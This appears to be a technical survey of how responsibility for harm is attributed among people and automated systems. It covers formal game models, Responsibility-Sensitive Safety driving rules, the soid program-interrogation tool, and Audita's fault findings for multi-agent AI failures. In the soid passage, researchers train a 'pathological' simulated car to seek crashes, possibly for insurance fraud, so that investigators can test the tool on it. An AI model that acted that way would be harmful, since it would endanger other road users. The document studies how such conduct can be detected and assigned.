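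*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) analyses a real case with the same structure. Barry Beach was serving a 100-year sentence for murder in Montana, where the governor could grant clemency only if a state board recommended it. In 2014, legislators introduced a bill to let the governor decide alone. If the legislature had rejected the bill and the board had refused clemency, nobody would have been responsible for keeping Beach in prison. The legislature and the board would both have been responsible for this gap in responsibility, because either could have left the final decision to the governor. The state House approved the bill in January 2015, and the governor granted clemency that November.

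Shi also considers a second test, under which someone is responsible if they *saw to it* that the outcome happened. This means they could guarantee the outcome from the start, kept that ability throughout, and removed the last chance of a different outcome. If the model begins when the dose reaches the clinicians, Clinician A passes this test by approving the dose. Shi proved that in any game with two participants, someone is responsible under at least one of the two tests for any outcome that was not inevitable. With three or more participants, it is possible that no one is responsible under either. If the model begins with the AI agent, Clinician A fails the second test despite acting the same way, because A could not have guaranteed an overdose before the agent proposed one.

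### Checking responsibility automatically

In model checking, a program tests whether a formula is true in a model of a system. The formula might state that an overdose occurred and that Clinician B was responsible for it. Shi proved that a program to find every endpoint where such a formula is true can run in time proportional to the size of the formula times the size of the game. The dosing tree has only 31 points, but each additional yes-or-no decision roughly doubles that number.

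A formula can describe the same procedure in much less space, but checking it is harder. To rule out gaps, a program must confirm that for every harmful combination of actions there is a participant with an alternative that would have prevented the harm for all later choices. Jiang and Naumov proved that this problem is Π₃-complete, where 3 is the number of alternating layers of "for every" and "there is". Ruling out diffusion is Π₂-complete, and so is ruling out both gaps and diffusion. Checking whether responsibility up to order *d* closes every gap is Π<sub>2d+1</sub>-complete, so each additional order adds two layers.

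De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, study rules about the order of events. LTLf is a logic with operators such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always", so it can express a requirement that an alert always comes before the pump delivers an excessive dose. The paper distinguishes **attribution**, which means determining after the event whether an agent is responsible for what occurred, from **anticipation**, which means determining beforehand whether an agent's strategy could make it responsible for a given outcome.

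They distinguish three forms of responsibility. An agent is actively responsible if its strategy made an avoidable outcome certain. It is passively responsible if a different strategy would have prevented the outcome. Its passive responsibility is *inexcusable* if that other strategy would also have done at least as well in every other situation the agent had to consider.

For example, a robot has to make sure that a plant receives water exactly once a day. It waters the plant in the morning, and then it rains in the evening. The robot is passively responsible for the overwatering, because the plant would have been watered exactly once if the robot had done nothing. But the robot has an excuse, because doing nothing would have failed on a dry day.

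The cost of these checks depends on which part of the problem grows:

| Form of responsibility | Longer formula for the outcome | Longer description of the environment | Larger strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | Polynomial |
| Inexcusable passive | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | Polynomial |

PSPACE problems can be solved with a manageable amount of memory but may take a very long time. For 2EXPTIME problems, the worst-case time can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where *n* is the input size. This is about 4 billion when *n* is 5. The computation needed for attribution grows only polynomially with the length of the incident record, so a long record is a much smaller problem than a complicated description of how other people might behave.

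The record also leaves out what others would have done. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore hold an agent responsible if *some* strategy consistent with the record would make the agent responsible. Under this rule, Clinician A is passively responsible because Clinician B might have been copying A, though nobody has shown that B was. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, acknowledge that their definition requires full knowledge of everyone's strategies, which is a strong demand when some participants are human.

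### A supervisor with a stop button

Suppose the hospital keeps the one-approval rule but adds a supervisor who can stop any pump. The pump starts 30 seconds after she receives the order, but she needs two minutes to compare the dose with its limit, so she cannot tell an overdose from a correct dose before the pump starts. On paper, the gap is still closed, because a human could have prevented every overdose by stopping the pump.

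Whether she is responsible depends on the definition and on which outcome the model counts as harmful:

| Definition | Harm means an overdose | Harm also includes missing a needed dose |
|---|---|---|
| She had an action that would have prevented the harm | Responsible | Responsible |
| Causal backward responsibility | Responsible | Responsible |
| Strategic backward responsibility | Responsible | Excused |
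| Inexcusable passive responsibility | Responsible | Excused |

The first two definitions ignore what she knew, and could make her a moral crumple zone for the hospital's system. Naumov and Tao reject the first definition for people with limited information. In their example, Bob must draw one of two straws without knowing which is short. One choice would give him the result he wants, but it would be unfair to blame him for not making it. They also require that the person knew which strategy would work.

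The supervisor knows one strategy that always prevents an overdose, which is to stop every pump. The last two definitions take her knowledge into account, but they excuse her only if the model counts the harm to patients who would miss the drugs they need, as well as the harm from overdoses. If the pump waited three minutes instead of 30 seconds, she could check the dose first, and she would be responsible under all four definitions.

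Workload is harder to handle. Suppose she has time to check only 30 of 60 orders before any pump starts. If she checks 30 and misses an overdose among the rest, she has an excuse, because checking a different 30 might have missed a different overdose. If she checks only 29, she has no excuse for missing the only overdose among the other 31, because she could have checked that order too. The definition doesn't allow for tiredness or for having done almost everything possible. It also excuses her in the first case only if the outcome is harm to *any* patient. If the formula names the harmed patient, checking that patient's order would always have been better.

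Some models represent limited ability with probabilities. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* describes two self-driving vehicles approaching a snowy junction. If they brake, the first has an 80% chance of stopping and the second has a 40% chance. Neither brakes, and they crash. The first vehicle's degree of responsibility is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24. These add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because there was a 12% chance of a crash even if both had braked.

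The same formula applies to the supervisor. Suppose one clinician approved an overdose and could certainly have blocked it, while the supervisor did nothing. If the supervisor would certainly have caught the error by trying, she and the clinician each have a degree of 0.5. If trying would have given her only a 10% chance of catching it, her degree falls to 0.05 and the clinician's rises to 0.95.

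Models can also represent delayed information. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) uses games with delayed observations, though its purpose is to block unsafe actions. For a real supervisor, someone would have to measure the delay and the chance of success. The hospital could insert known errors into practice orders and count how many she catches. It would have to run the test at the end of a long shift as well as on a quiet morning. The result still would not show whether she felt free to stop a senior colleague's order.

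## Fault as departure from a formal rule

Naumov's uncle, who braked at a yellow light, could have prevented the lorry from hitting his car, but few people would say the collision was his fault. Courts often decide fault by asking whether someone took reasonable care. A program cannot check "reasonable care" until somebody turns it into a rule with definite numbers, and researchers have tried to do this for self-driving cars.

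### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical rules for driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a company that works on self-driving technology. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) describes it as one interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care when doing things that could harm others.

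No car can guarantee that it will never be in a collision, because a driver with cars on every side of a motorway can do nothing if they close in. RSS therefore aims only to ensure that a car never causes a collision and makes up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes where it can. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argue that test driving is too slow a way to establish safety. Showing that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again after changing the planning software.

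RSS begins with five common-sense rules:

1. Do not run into the car in front.
2. Do not cut in dangerously.
3. Do not insist on your right of way if another road user fails to yield.
4. Take extra care where you cannot see well.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

Turning these into definitions takes some care. "Whoever hits from behind is responsible" gives the wrong answer if the front car rolls backwards down a hill into the car behind it. Similarly, a car with a green light has priority, but it must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if it has room to stop.

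Under RSS, a situation is *dangerous* when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Each car must then make a *proper response*, and if they collide, a car that failed to do so is responsible. The proper response depends on how the danger arose. A driver who has come too close to the car ahead must brake. A car that cuts in from the next lane must stop moving across. The driver behind it has to take evasive action only if that car keeps moving across and the driver can safely avoid it.

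### The safe following distance

The formula for following another car assumes the worst behaviour that RSS treats as reasonable. The front car brakes hard. The rear car accelerates until its response time is over and then brakes more gently. The minimum safe distance is

d = v<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½aρ² + (v<sub>r</sub> + aρ)²/(2b) − v<sub>f</sub>²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative, where:

- *d* is the distance between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car
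- *v<sub>r</sub>* and *v<sub>f</sub>* are the speeds of the rear and front cars
- *ρ* is the rear car's response time
- *a* is the rear car's maximum acceleration during the response time
- *b* is the minimum braking the rear car must then apply
- *B* is the maximum braking expected of the front car

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with *ρ* = 1 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s². Then

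d = 20 + 1 + 22²/8 − 20²/16 = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

The rear car needs 81.5 m to stop and the front car needs 25 m, so the gap has to cover the difference.

A car following at 40 m is 16.5 m too close. Within one second of the gap becoming unsafe, it must start braking at 4 m/s² or more, and continue until the gap is safe again. If it keeps following at 40 m, it breaks the rule. A program can detect this from a log of both vehicles' speeds and the gap between them.

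The breach does not mean a crash was likely. If the front car braked at 8 m/s² and the rear car did the same a second later, without accelerating first, they would stop 20 m apart. The formula relies on only 4 m/s² from the rear car because it is meant to let drivers stop without emergency braking. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes *b* as the hardest braking that is still comfortable.

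### What researchers have proved

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that if all road users follow the rules, no collisions will occur. They considered each pair of cars over time. The cars start in a safe situation and cannot collide without first entering a dangerous one. When the situation becomes dangerous, their proper responses prevent a collision until it is safe again or the cars are no longer approaching each other. The same argument applies each time the situation becomes dangerous.

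Considering cars in pairs is enough because the responses RSS requires never conflict. A car can calculate the limit that each neighbour places on its acceleration and obey the strictest. This would fail if RSS also required drivers to speed up when someone approached quickly from behind, because they might have to brake for the car ahead at the same time.

That proof was written for human readers. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked part of the theory with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. They considered two cars in one lane, travelling either in the same direction or towards each other. For cars travelling in the same direction, they proved that if both braked at any moment, the rear car would have room to stop behind the front one. They also proved that the safe distance is the shortest possible,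 because from any smaller gap some behaviour within the assumed limits leads to a collision.

Strauss and Mitsch then connected the proof to code. RSS allows a car at a safe distance to choose any acceleration within its limits, but a working controller must pick one. They showed how to prove that a controller's choices always fall within the permitted range, so that the safety proof covers the controller too. They also proved that their method of translating such controllers into Python preserves safety, assuming that Python calculates exactly and doesn't round numbers. They left sideways movement for future work.

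For longer manoeuvres, a group of researchers in Japan developed a program logic called dFHL. A statement in this logic has the form

{A} α {B} : S.

It means that if condition *A* is true at the start, the driving program *α* will finish with *B* true, and *S* will remain true throughout. When a car pulls over, for example, *A* describes the starting speeds and gaps, *B* is that the car has stopped at the chosen place, and *S* is that it keeps a safe distance from other cars. The end of one manoeuvre can be the start of the next, so researchers can write separate proofs for a lane change and a stop and then join them.

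Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, extended this logic to a car turning right across the path of an oncoming car where traffic drives on the left. Their algorithm takes a planned response and finds starting conditions under which it is safe. In their experiments, these conditions were safe without being too cautious. Such cases need their own rules. Haydon and colleagues cite a test in which a simulated car using an RSS software library still behaved dangerously at an intersection, because the library essentially applied the following-distance rule there.

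According to Hasuo, proving that a whole vehicle complies is difficult because the number of driving scenarios is huge and controllers that use machine learning are hard to analyse. One way around the second problem is to let a learned controller drive while a simple program monitors it and switches to a simple backup controller when necessary. This resembles the Airlock in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, which blocks an agent's action unless the agent can prove that the action complies.

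*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) models this design for a car that must stop at a fixed point. The learned controller stays in charge only if the car could accelerate as hard as possible for two more control cycles and still brake comfortably in time. Suppose a cycle lasts one second and the car is travelling at 10 m/s, with the same acceleration and braking limits as before. After two seconds it could have covered 24 m and reached 14 m/s, from which it needs another 24.5 m to stop. The backup must take over if less than 48.5 m remains. The proof holds however the learned controller makes its choices, provided the car stays within its stated limits.

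### From "no collision" to "at fault"

Haydon and colleagues prove that no collision will occur if all vehicles comply with the rules, and they assume that all vehicles do comply. A collision therefore shows that someone broke a rule or that the model was wrong. It does not show who was at fault, and more than one driver may have been.

A breach may also make no difference to whether a collision occurs. Hasuo mentions a comet that hits the front car and stops it dead. If the rear car was following at 40 m and braked at 4 m/s² after one second, it would hit the front car at about 15.5 m/s. If it was following at the required 56.5 m, it would still hit the front car, but at about 10.4 m/s. Following too closely made the collision worse but was not a but-for cause of it.

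RSS also gives the front car a duty not to brake harder than *B* in a dangerous situation. Taken literally, this means that a driver who brakes at 9 m/s² to avoid a child, and is hit by a car following too closely, shares responsibility for the collision. Hasuo treats the comet as an act of God that excuses the rear car. A court could excuse the front driver as well, but the formula makes no such exception.

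Hasuo writes that a vehicle is not responsible for an accident if it respected the RSS principles, and that whoever broke them is liable. This goes beyond what the proofs show. Compliance is good evidence of careful driving if the rule is sensible, but whether a breach makes someone liable is a question of law.

### A crash with no clear culprit

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a collision that is hard to judge by their own definitions. A yellow car follows a red car at a safe distance. The red car hides a blue car that has stopped in the lane ahead. At the last moment, the red car swerves around the blue one. The yellow car cannot swerve because another car is beside it, so it hits the blue car.

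The driver of the yellow car followed the rules. RSS allows drivers to assume that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. Otherwise, they would always have to leave enough room to stop for a hidden stationary car. At 30 m/s, even with strong braking of 10 m/s², stopping would take about 45 m, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that drivers on highways often leave much less.

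The red car broke the rules by getting too close to the blue one, but it was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether anyone can blame the red car. Their theorem still holds, because the crash would not have happened if the red car had also complied.

This apparent responsibility gap seems to result from looking for a culprit only among the cars that collided. If the red car had braked in time, the yellow car could have stopped behind it, so the red car is a but-for cause of the collision. It also fits their general definition, under which an agent is responsible for an accident if it failed to make a proper response. However, an investigator might have trouble finding the red car, since it could have driven away undamaged.

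A child hidden behind a parked car is a more troubling case. RSS allows a driver to assume that the child will not run into the road. If the child runs out too late for the car to stop, the driver has still complied with RSS, although many people would expect drivers to slow down near a school. The assumptions about hidden road users can vary from place to place, so a regulator could set stricter ones near schools.

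### Questioning a program about its decisions

RSS is useful when somebody has set a rule before the accident. Investigators may also want to know why a program acted as it did. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents soid, a tool that investigators can use to find out what a program would have done in other circumstances. They need the program's code and log to use it.

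Their main example is a simulated crash at an intersection. A self-driving car without the right of way detects another car signalling a right turn, so it drives on. The other car goes straight and they collide. The self-driving car might be a standard one that relied on the signal, an impatient one that ignores the risk of a crash, or a "pathological" one that looks for chances to crash, perhaps for insurance fraud. The standard and pathological cars could give the same explanation, that moving would probably not cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal. What they would have done in other situations can help tell them apart.

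One query asks whether a different turn signal could have led the car to stay where it was:

1. The investigator selects the moment when the car entered the intersection. The log gives everything the program received as input, including the other car's position and its right-turn signal.
2. The investigator allows the signal to take any of its three values and keeps the other inputs the same. The tool excludes the combination that actually occurred.
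3. The tool runs the program with a symbol in place of the signal, a technique called symbolic execution. This produces a logical formula for each route the program could take through its code. Here there are three.
4. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula or proves that there are none, looks for a signal that would make the car stay still.

The solver found such a signal for the standard car. For the other two, it proved that none existed. Each answer took about eight seconds. A broader query also allowed the other car's position to vary:

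| Question | Standard | Impatient | Pathological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a different signal have kept the car still? | Yes | No | No |
| Could a different signal or position have kept it still? | Yes | No | Yes |

Together, the answers distinguish all three cars. The broader query took two to five minutes because the program had 19 possible routes and the solver had to handle a continuous range of positions.

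Judson and colleagues knew which answers to expect because they had trained the cars to differ, rewarding the impatient car only for speed and the pathological car mainly for crashing. An investigator who did not know this would have a harder job, because a car that sometimes stays still might be waiting for a victim or might just be cautious, and the investigator could not use the solver to determine which description is fair.

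Their other test used a program that classified a patient's health risk from body mass index. The program expected kilograms and metres but received pounds and inches, so it wrongly classified the patient as low risk. In about four seconds, soid found a weight at which the program would have returned "high risk". A tool that examined only the learned decision tree would have missed the error, because the tree worked correctly on the incorrect number it received.

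Similarly, in the dosing example, an investigator could use the solver to look for any dose above the limit that the checking program would not have flagged. If the solver found such a dose for only one drug, that drug would be a good place to start looking for a faulty update.

There are several limits to what these answers establish:

- **The evidence has to be genuine.** The tool assumes that the log is true and that the code is what was running at the time.
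- **The program cannot involve chance.** The 2023 version of soid handled only programs that always give the same output for the same input.
- **The surroundings do not react.** The tool shows what the car would have decided, but investigators need a simulation to find out whether the crash would still have happened.
- **Deep neural networks are missing.** The test cars used simpler learned models. Judson and colleagues suggested adding specialised solvers for neural networks, but the slowdown from a single range of positions suggests that this could be expensive.

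The method can also check whether code follows RSS. Judson and colleagues print a short program for the following-distance rule as an example of code soid could examine, though their simulated cars did not use it. One comparison in the printed program is reversed, so it demands braking during the response time and permits acceleration afterwards. An investigator could find the mistake by asking whether the program ever lets the rear car accelerate after its response time in a dangerous situation. Du and Chen's Audita (2026) applies formal tests of breach to a different kind of evidence, the messages that AI agents send one another.

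### Who sets the numbers?

An obvious criticism of RSS is that the parameters are policy choices. Changing one of them can change who was at fault, even though everyone drove in exactly the same way. For two cars travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m apart:

| Parameters | Safe distance | Is the rear car too close? |
|---|---|---|
| As in the worked example | 56.5 m | Yes |
| Response time of 0.3 s instead of 1 s | 34.1 m | No |
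| Minimum rear braking of 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 36.3 m | No |
| Maximum front braking of 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 61.5 m | Yes |
| No limit on front braking | 81.5 m | Yes |

The 0.3-second response time comes from example values that Hasuo quotes. It may be realistic for a computer, but a manufacturer also benefits from assuming a short response time, because its cars can then follow others more closely without breaking the rule.

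Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the parameters involve a trade-off. Assuming the front car can brake very hard makes the model safer but forces drivers to leave gaps that would disrupt traffic. They want regulators to set the values, because these determine what drivers may assume about one another. The values could differ for humans and computers, and for wet or icy roads.

Their examples show how difficult the trade-off is. They reject a 45 m gap at 30 m/s as impractical on highways, but their formula requires 102.75 m at that speed with the parameters of the worked example. The stronger braking they assumed for the 45 m figure accounts for much of the difference.

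The usual reply to the criticism is that vague standards involve the same choices but leave them unstated. A court that finds a driver "too close" also relies on some idea of how quickly drivers should react, but may never state a number. With RSS, the driver's lawyer can argue that a one-second reaction time is unreasonable, and everyone can see how much depends on that number.

Explicit numbers also let outsiders find mistakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a pedestrian running along a residential road at 10 km/h, with a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s². They say cars should not enter the runner's path less than about 15 m ahead, but those parameters give about 5.2 m. If a car pulled out 10 m ahead and the runner crashed into it, the car would be responsible under the published figure and the runner under the corrected one.

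This reply works well for disputes about parameters. It is less helpful when the model leaves something out, such as a driver's reason for braking hard, because no parameter represents it. The basic following-distance rule also leaves out measurement error, since it takes the speeds and positions as given. If a car's sensors report a gap of 60 m when it is really 40 m, a program that checks only that car's log will find no breach. Hasuo describes research on making the rules tolerate such errors, but a regulator would still have to decide how large an error to allow for.

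## Audita, a system that goes from signed messages to findings of fault

When a team of AI agents fails at a task, its developers want to know which agent went wrong and when. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) turned this question into a standard test called Who&When, which consists of 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. In each log, experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Language models given the logs identified the right agent at most 53.5% of the time and the right step at most 14.2% of the time.

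Scores have risen since. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces how each suspected mistake spread. It identified the right agent in up to 72.3% of the logs and the right step in up to 52.7%.

High scores on such tests do not always require reading the log. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a rule that always names the last step was right 67–96% of the time on three sets of customer-service tasks. On Who&When, the best rules of this kind were right only 12–16% of the time, about as good as the original judges and far worse than DeFA.

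Even a method with a perfect score on Who&When would not settle responsibility in the dosing example, because methods of this kind assume the log is accurate and identify a single culprit. The overdose happened only because two programs and at least one clinician failed. Du and Chen designed Audita to verify the log first and then allow for several causes. It combines signed records, registered duties, causal models and replay.

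### From messages to findings

In Audita, every message carries its author's signature, the effect the author intends, and citations of the earlier messages the author is acting on. The system rejects commands without citations and requires a receipt for every delivery. In the dosing example, each clinician's approval would cite the agent's proposal, and the order to the pump would cite the approvals. Du and Chen treat a citation as an admission that the message's author acted because of the cited message.

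The operator declares the harmful outcome as a condition that a program can test, such as "the pump delivered more than this patient's limit". Audita follows the citations back from that outcome and collects every verified message that led to it. It also adds any required action that nobody took, such as an alert that the checking program should have sent. The same procedure works for an injury or a spoiled batch of products, but the condition must become true at a particular moment, so Audita doesn't cover harm that builds up gradually.

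Next, Audita checks whether each command took effect. Suppose the pump's software ignored Clinician B's approval because B's credential had expired. A transcript would show two similar approvals, but B's had no effect, so B's degree of responsibility is 0 and A's rises from 1/2 to 1.

Audita grades the remaining candidates with Halpern's modified definition of causation and the degree formula described earlier. Each participant's degree is the highest degree of any of its messages, so nobody can lower their degree by splitting one command into several. If evidence is missing, the degree becomes a range. For example, if someone deletes Clinician B's approval from a sealed log, the remaining entries don't show whether B approved the dose. Clinician A's degree is 1/2 if B did and 1 if B did not, so Audita reports the range from 1/2 to 1 and names B as the author of the missing entry.

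Before reporting a cause, Audita reruns the incident without it. It reports the cause only if the probability of harm falls by at least a margin chosen in advance.

The findings for each participant have four parts, which Du and Chen take from the law of negligence: duty, breach, causation and harm. A participant is "culpable" only if it breached a duty and was also a cause. Suppose the hospital had rewritten duties 3 and 4 as "Do not approve a dose above the limit shown on the order". The findings for the overdose would be:

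| Participant | Duty | Breach? | Degree | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Propose a dose within the limit | Yes | 1 | Culpable |
| Checking program | Raise an alert on any dose above the limit | Yes | 1 | Culpable |
| Clinicians A and B | Do not approve a dose above the limit shown | Yes | 1/2 each | Culpable |
| Infusion pump | Deliver the approved dose | No | 1 | Involved but not culpable |

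The pump was a cause of the harm, but it breached no duty because it only carried out the order. If Clinician B's credential had expired, B would have breached a duty without causing the harm. A method that names one culprit cannot express either finding.

Audita judges a breach only from a participant's own messages, the required actions it did not take and the information it had received. None of these shows whether a clinician compared the dose with its limit, so the hospital would need to rewrite the duties.

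Audita can label software "culpable", even though software cannot be held to account. Du and Chen offer the findings as evidence for insurers, regulators and courts, which would still have to decide who answers for the AI agent.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions:

- **Replay is possible.** Investigators can rerun every component exactly.
- **The record covers all influence.** Participants affect one another only through recorded messages. A pharmacist's phone call to Clinician A would break this assumption.
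- **Nobody steals a signing key.** A valid signature then shows who sent the message, though the sender may still be malicious.

Du and Chen tested a failure of the second assumption by moving 31% of the coordination in their simulations off the recorded channel. Audita then missed some responsibility (0.157 on their scale) but never assigned anyone too much.

Signatures and sealed logs protect against forgery. In 450 tests on unsigned logs, forged entries always caused an innocent participant to be blamed. The same forgeries changed no findings when Audita used its signed record.

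Insiders with valid keys are a harder problem, because they can make an innocent participant a genuine cause of the harm. Du and Chen proved that Audita will still not find that participant culpable if it complied with its duties. In 600 simulated incidents, insiders raised an innocent participant's degree to 1 every time, and Audita never found that participant culpable. The definition of "culpable" already requires a breach that the participant's own messages or omissions demonstrate, which makes the proof short but also means the protection is only as good as the list of duties.

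Du and Chen also proved that if a company has registered in advance how each participant should behave, Audita can produce a certificate showing which departures from that standard shifted the blame, and can grade each insider's part in shifting it. They further proved that nobody can use these certificates to convict a participant who complied with its duties.

Deleting evidence from a sealed log cannot clear a culprit unnoticed either. Audita reports the gap and the author of the missing entry, and the top of the culprit's range never falls below the original degree.

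The last main theorem shows that no test for breach based only on records can both clear everyone who followed their duties and catch everyone whose wrong output caused harm. This holds whenever people or programs can follow all their duties and still make mistakes. Suppose a clinician makes every required check, weighs the symptoms carefully and still chooses the wrong drug, which harms the patient. The test would have to clear the clinician for complying and also catch them for the error.

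Du and Chen chose not to count honest mistakes as faults. A test that caught every harmful error and never flagged a correct answer would have to determine the right drug for each patient, which is the clinician's job.

### Experiments

In the main experiment, a team of language models solved school mathematics problems from GSM8K, a public collection. The team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator with a duty to combine the solvers' answers by a fixed rule, and a verifier. Du and Chen deliberately introduced faults and ran three sets of 480 cases.

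For physical accidents, they built CulpaBench, a collection of more than 1,000 simulated incidents in a facility where robots work near people. They based the incident types mainly on 42 public records of real robot accidents.

They measured each method's error as the total difference between the degrees it reported and the true ones, so 0 is perfect:

| Method | Mathematics failures | Simulated accidents |
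|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge reading the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita | 0.159 | 0.000 |

The figure of 0.159 comes from a version of Audita without access to the correct answers. A version with access scored 0.170, but this difference is much smaller than the variation between the three sets of cases. Audita's lead over Shapley values depends on the model being audited. When the team used a much smaller model, Shapley values had the lower error, 0.041 compared with 0.111 for Audita.

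In most of the mathematics failures, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible. Du and Chen report a share of 95–98%, but their counts for the three sets (56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41) give 91–98%. The share is high largely because they gave the aggregator a duty that, if met, would have prevented nearly every wrong answer, so it shared responsibility for nearly every one that got through. A team without such a duty would have fewer joint failures.

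CulpaBench includes 300 accidents that nobody caused. Audita named no culprit in any of them, while the language-model judges named one every time, even though their instructions allowed "none" as an answer.

Du and Chen also tested Audita on 74 accidents of a type they had kept out of development. In these accidents, a robot struck a maintenance worker because a supervisor had not sent a required halt. Audita blamed only the supervisor, while the judges blamed an innocent participant in 67–100% of runs unless their instructions listed the supervisor as a candidate.

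Audita's perfect score on the simulated accidents shows that the software applies its definition of responsibility correctly, but not that the definition is a good one, because Du and Chen used the same definition to calculate the true degrees. They wrote a separate program for that calculation, and comparing its results with Audita's exposed a bug in how Audita treated some halt commands. Scoring against these degrees also puts the judges at a disadvantage, since a judge that can name only one culprit will always lose points when two participants have a degree of 1/2.

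The simulations also may not closely resemble real accidents. None of the 42 accident records involved two causes that would each have been enough on its own, like the clinicians' approvals. Du and Chen included this type of case because legal scholars and philosophers discuss it.

School mathematics is also an unusually easy setting because every problem has a known answer and a program can check whether the aggregator followed its rule. Few hospital duties are that clear. Du and Chen have not yet tested Audita on physical robots or commercial systems.

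In a separate experiment, they kept the causal facts the same and changed only the duty standard, which flipped findings of culpability in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that every finding should come with the standard used to reach it. In the dosing example, whoever wrote the duty register would strongly influence who looked culpable after the overdose, even if every signature was valid and every replay was exact.

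Audita's exhaustive search is also slow when many messages could be causes. It took 0.92 seconds with 8 candidate messages, 15 seconds with 12 and 62 seconds with 14. If the time keeps doubling with each added candidate, 20 candidates would take about an hour and 30 would take 47 days.

### Replay as evidence

A replay is good evidence only if it reproduces the original run when nothing has changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show how a replay can fail to do this. They saved the state of a test environment at 24 points, restored each saved state, and compared what happened next with the original run. The environment included tools that failed at random.

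The restored copies had identical fingerprints and always behaved alike, so comparing them only with one another would not have revealed a problem. But they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Restoring that position made all 24 points match.

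Audita first reruns the incident unchanged. If the rerun does not match the record, Audita does not report a cause. An exact match requires fixed models, recorded random seeds and one replay at a time, because running several at once can change how the computer rounds numbers.

Exact replay is often possible but not guaranteed. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that 70 of 94 runs on real software tasks replayed exactly. The other 24 printed values that change from run to run, such as random tokens.

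A hospital that rents an AI model over the internet usually cannot fix the model in this way. For such systems, Audita replays the incident many times with and without the suspected cause. It reports the cause only if

observed fall in the probability of harm ≥ δ + 2√(ln(4/α)/(2n)),

where:

- *δ* is the smallest fall that counts
- *α* is the accepted chance of reporting a false cause
- *n* is the number of replays in each group

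With *δ* = 0.1 and *α* = 0.05, the observed fall must be at least 0.40 after 100 replays, or 0.19 after 1,000. If removing Clinician A's approval really lowered the probability of an overdose by 0.3, Audita would usually fail to report it after 100 replays. The rule makes false accusations rare, but it misses many real causes unless investigators can run many replays.

An agent may also succeed on a second attempt by luck. Canale and Soulis (2026) control for this in *ReplayRCA* by replaying the agent's original action as a placebo and letting the agent continue from there. They asked 13 AI models to fix 62 failed runs in a simulated retailer's back office by changing one action in each. The best model's changes raised the success rate 51.3 percentage points above the placebo's, but no difference between models was statistically reliable.

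Canale and Soulis caution that an action that rescues a run is not necessarily where the trouble began. In the dosing example, stopping the pump would save the patient even though the pump was not at fault.

### Rival methods

Most rival methods read a log without rerunning anything. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace information back from the failure and look for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. A language model then judges whether correcting each suspected step would have saved the run. In their comparison, this method found the wrong step in 50.0% of the Who&When logs from automatically designed teams, while AgenTracer, a model trained for the task, found it in 37.3%. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), such methods generally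 need either a lot of computation or training examples in which someone has marked the wrong step.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) is closer to Audita. It has the agent make one decision again, reruns everything that follows, and measures how often the outcome changes. For steps that interact, it uses Shapley values. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that it was validated only on two artificial models.

| Method | Reruns the incident? | Can divide responsibility? | Right agent on Who&When | Right step on Who&When |
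|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judges | No | No | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | No | No | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| Deng and colleagues | No | No | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| *Causal Agent Replay* | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Audita, reading logs only | No | No | 40.8% | 32.1% |

The figures for Liao and colleagues combine their results for the two parts of the test, weighted by the number of logs in each. Audita cannot rerun the Who&When logs, so Du and Chen tested a reduced version that only reads them. This version did about as well as ordinary judges, which suggests that Audita's advantage depends on having a system to rerun.

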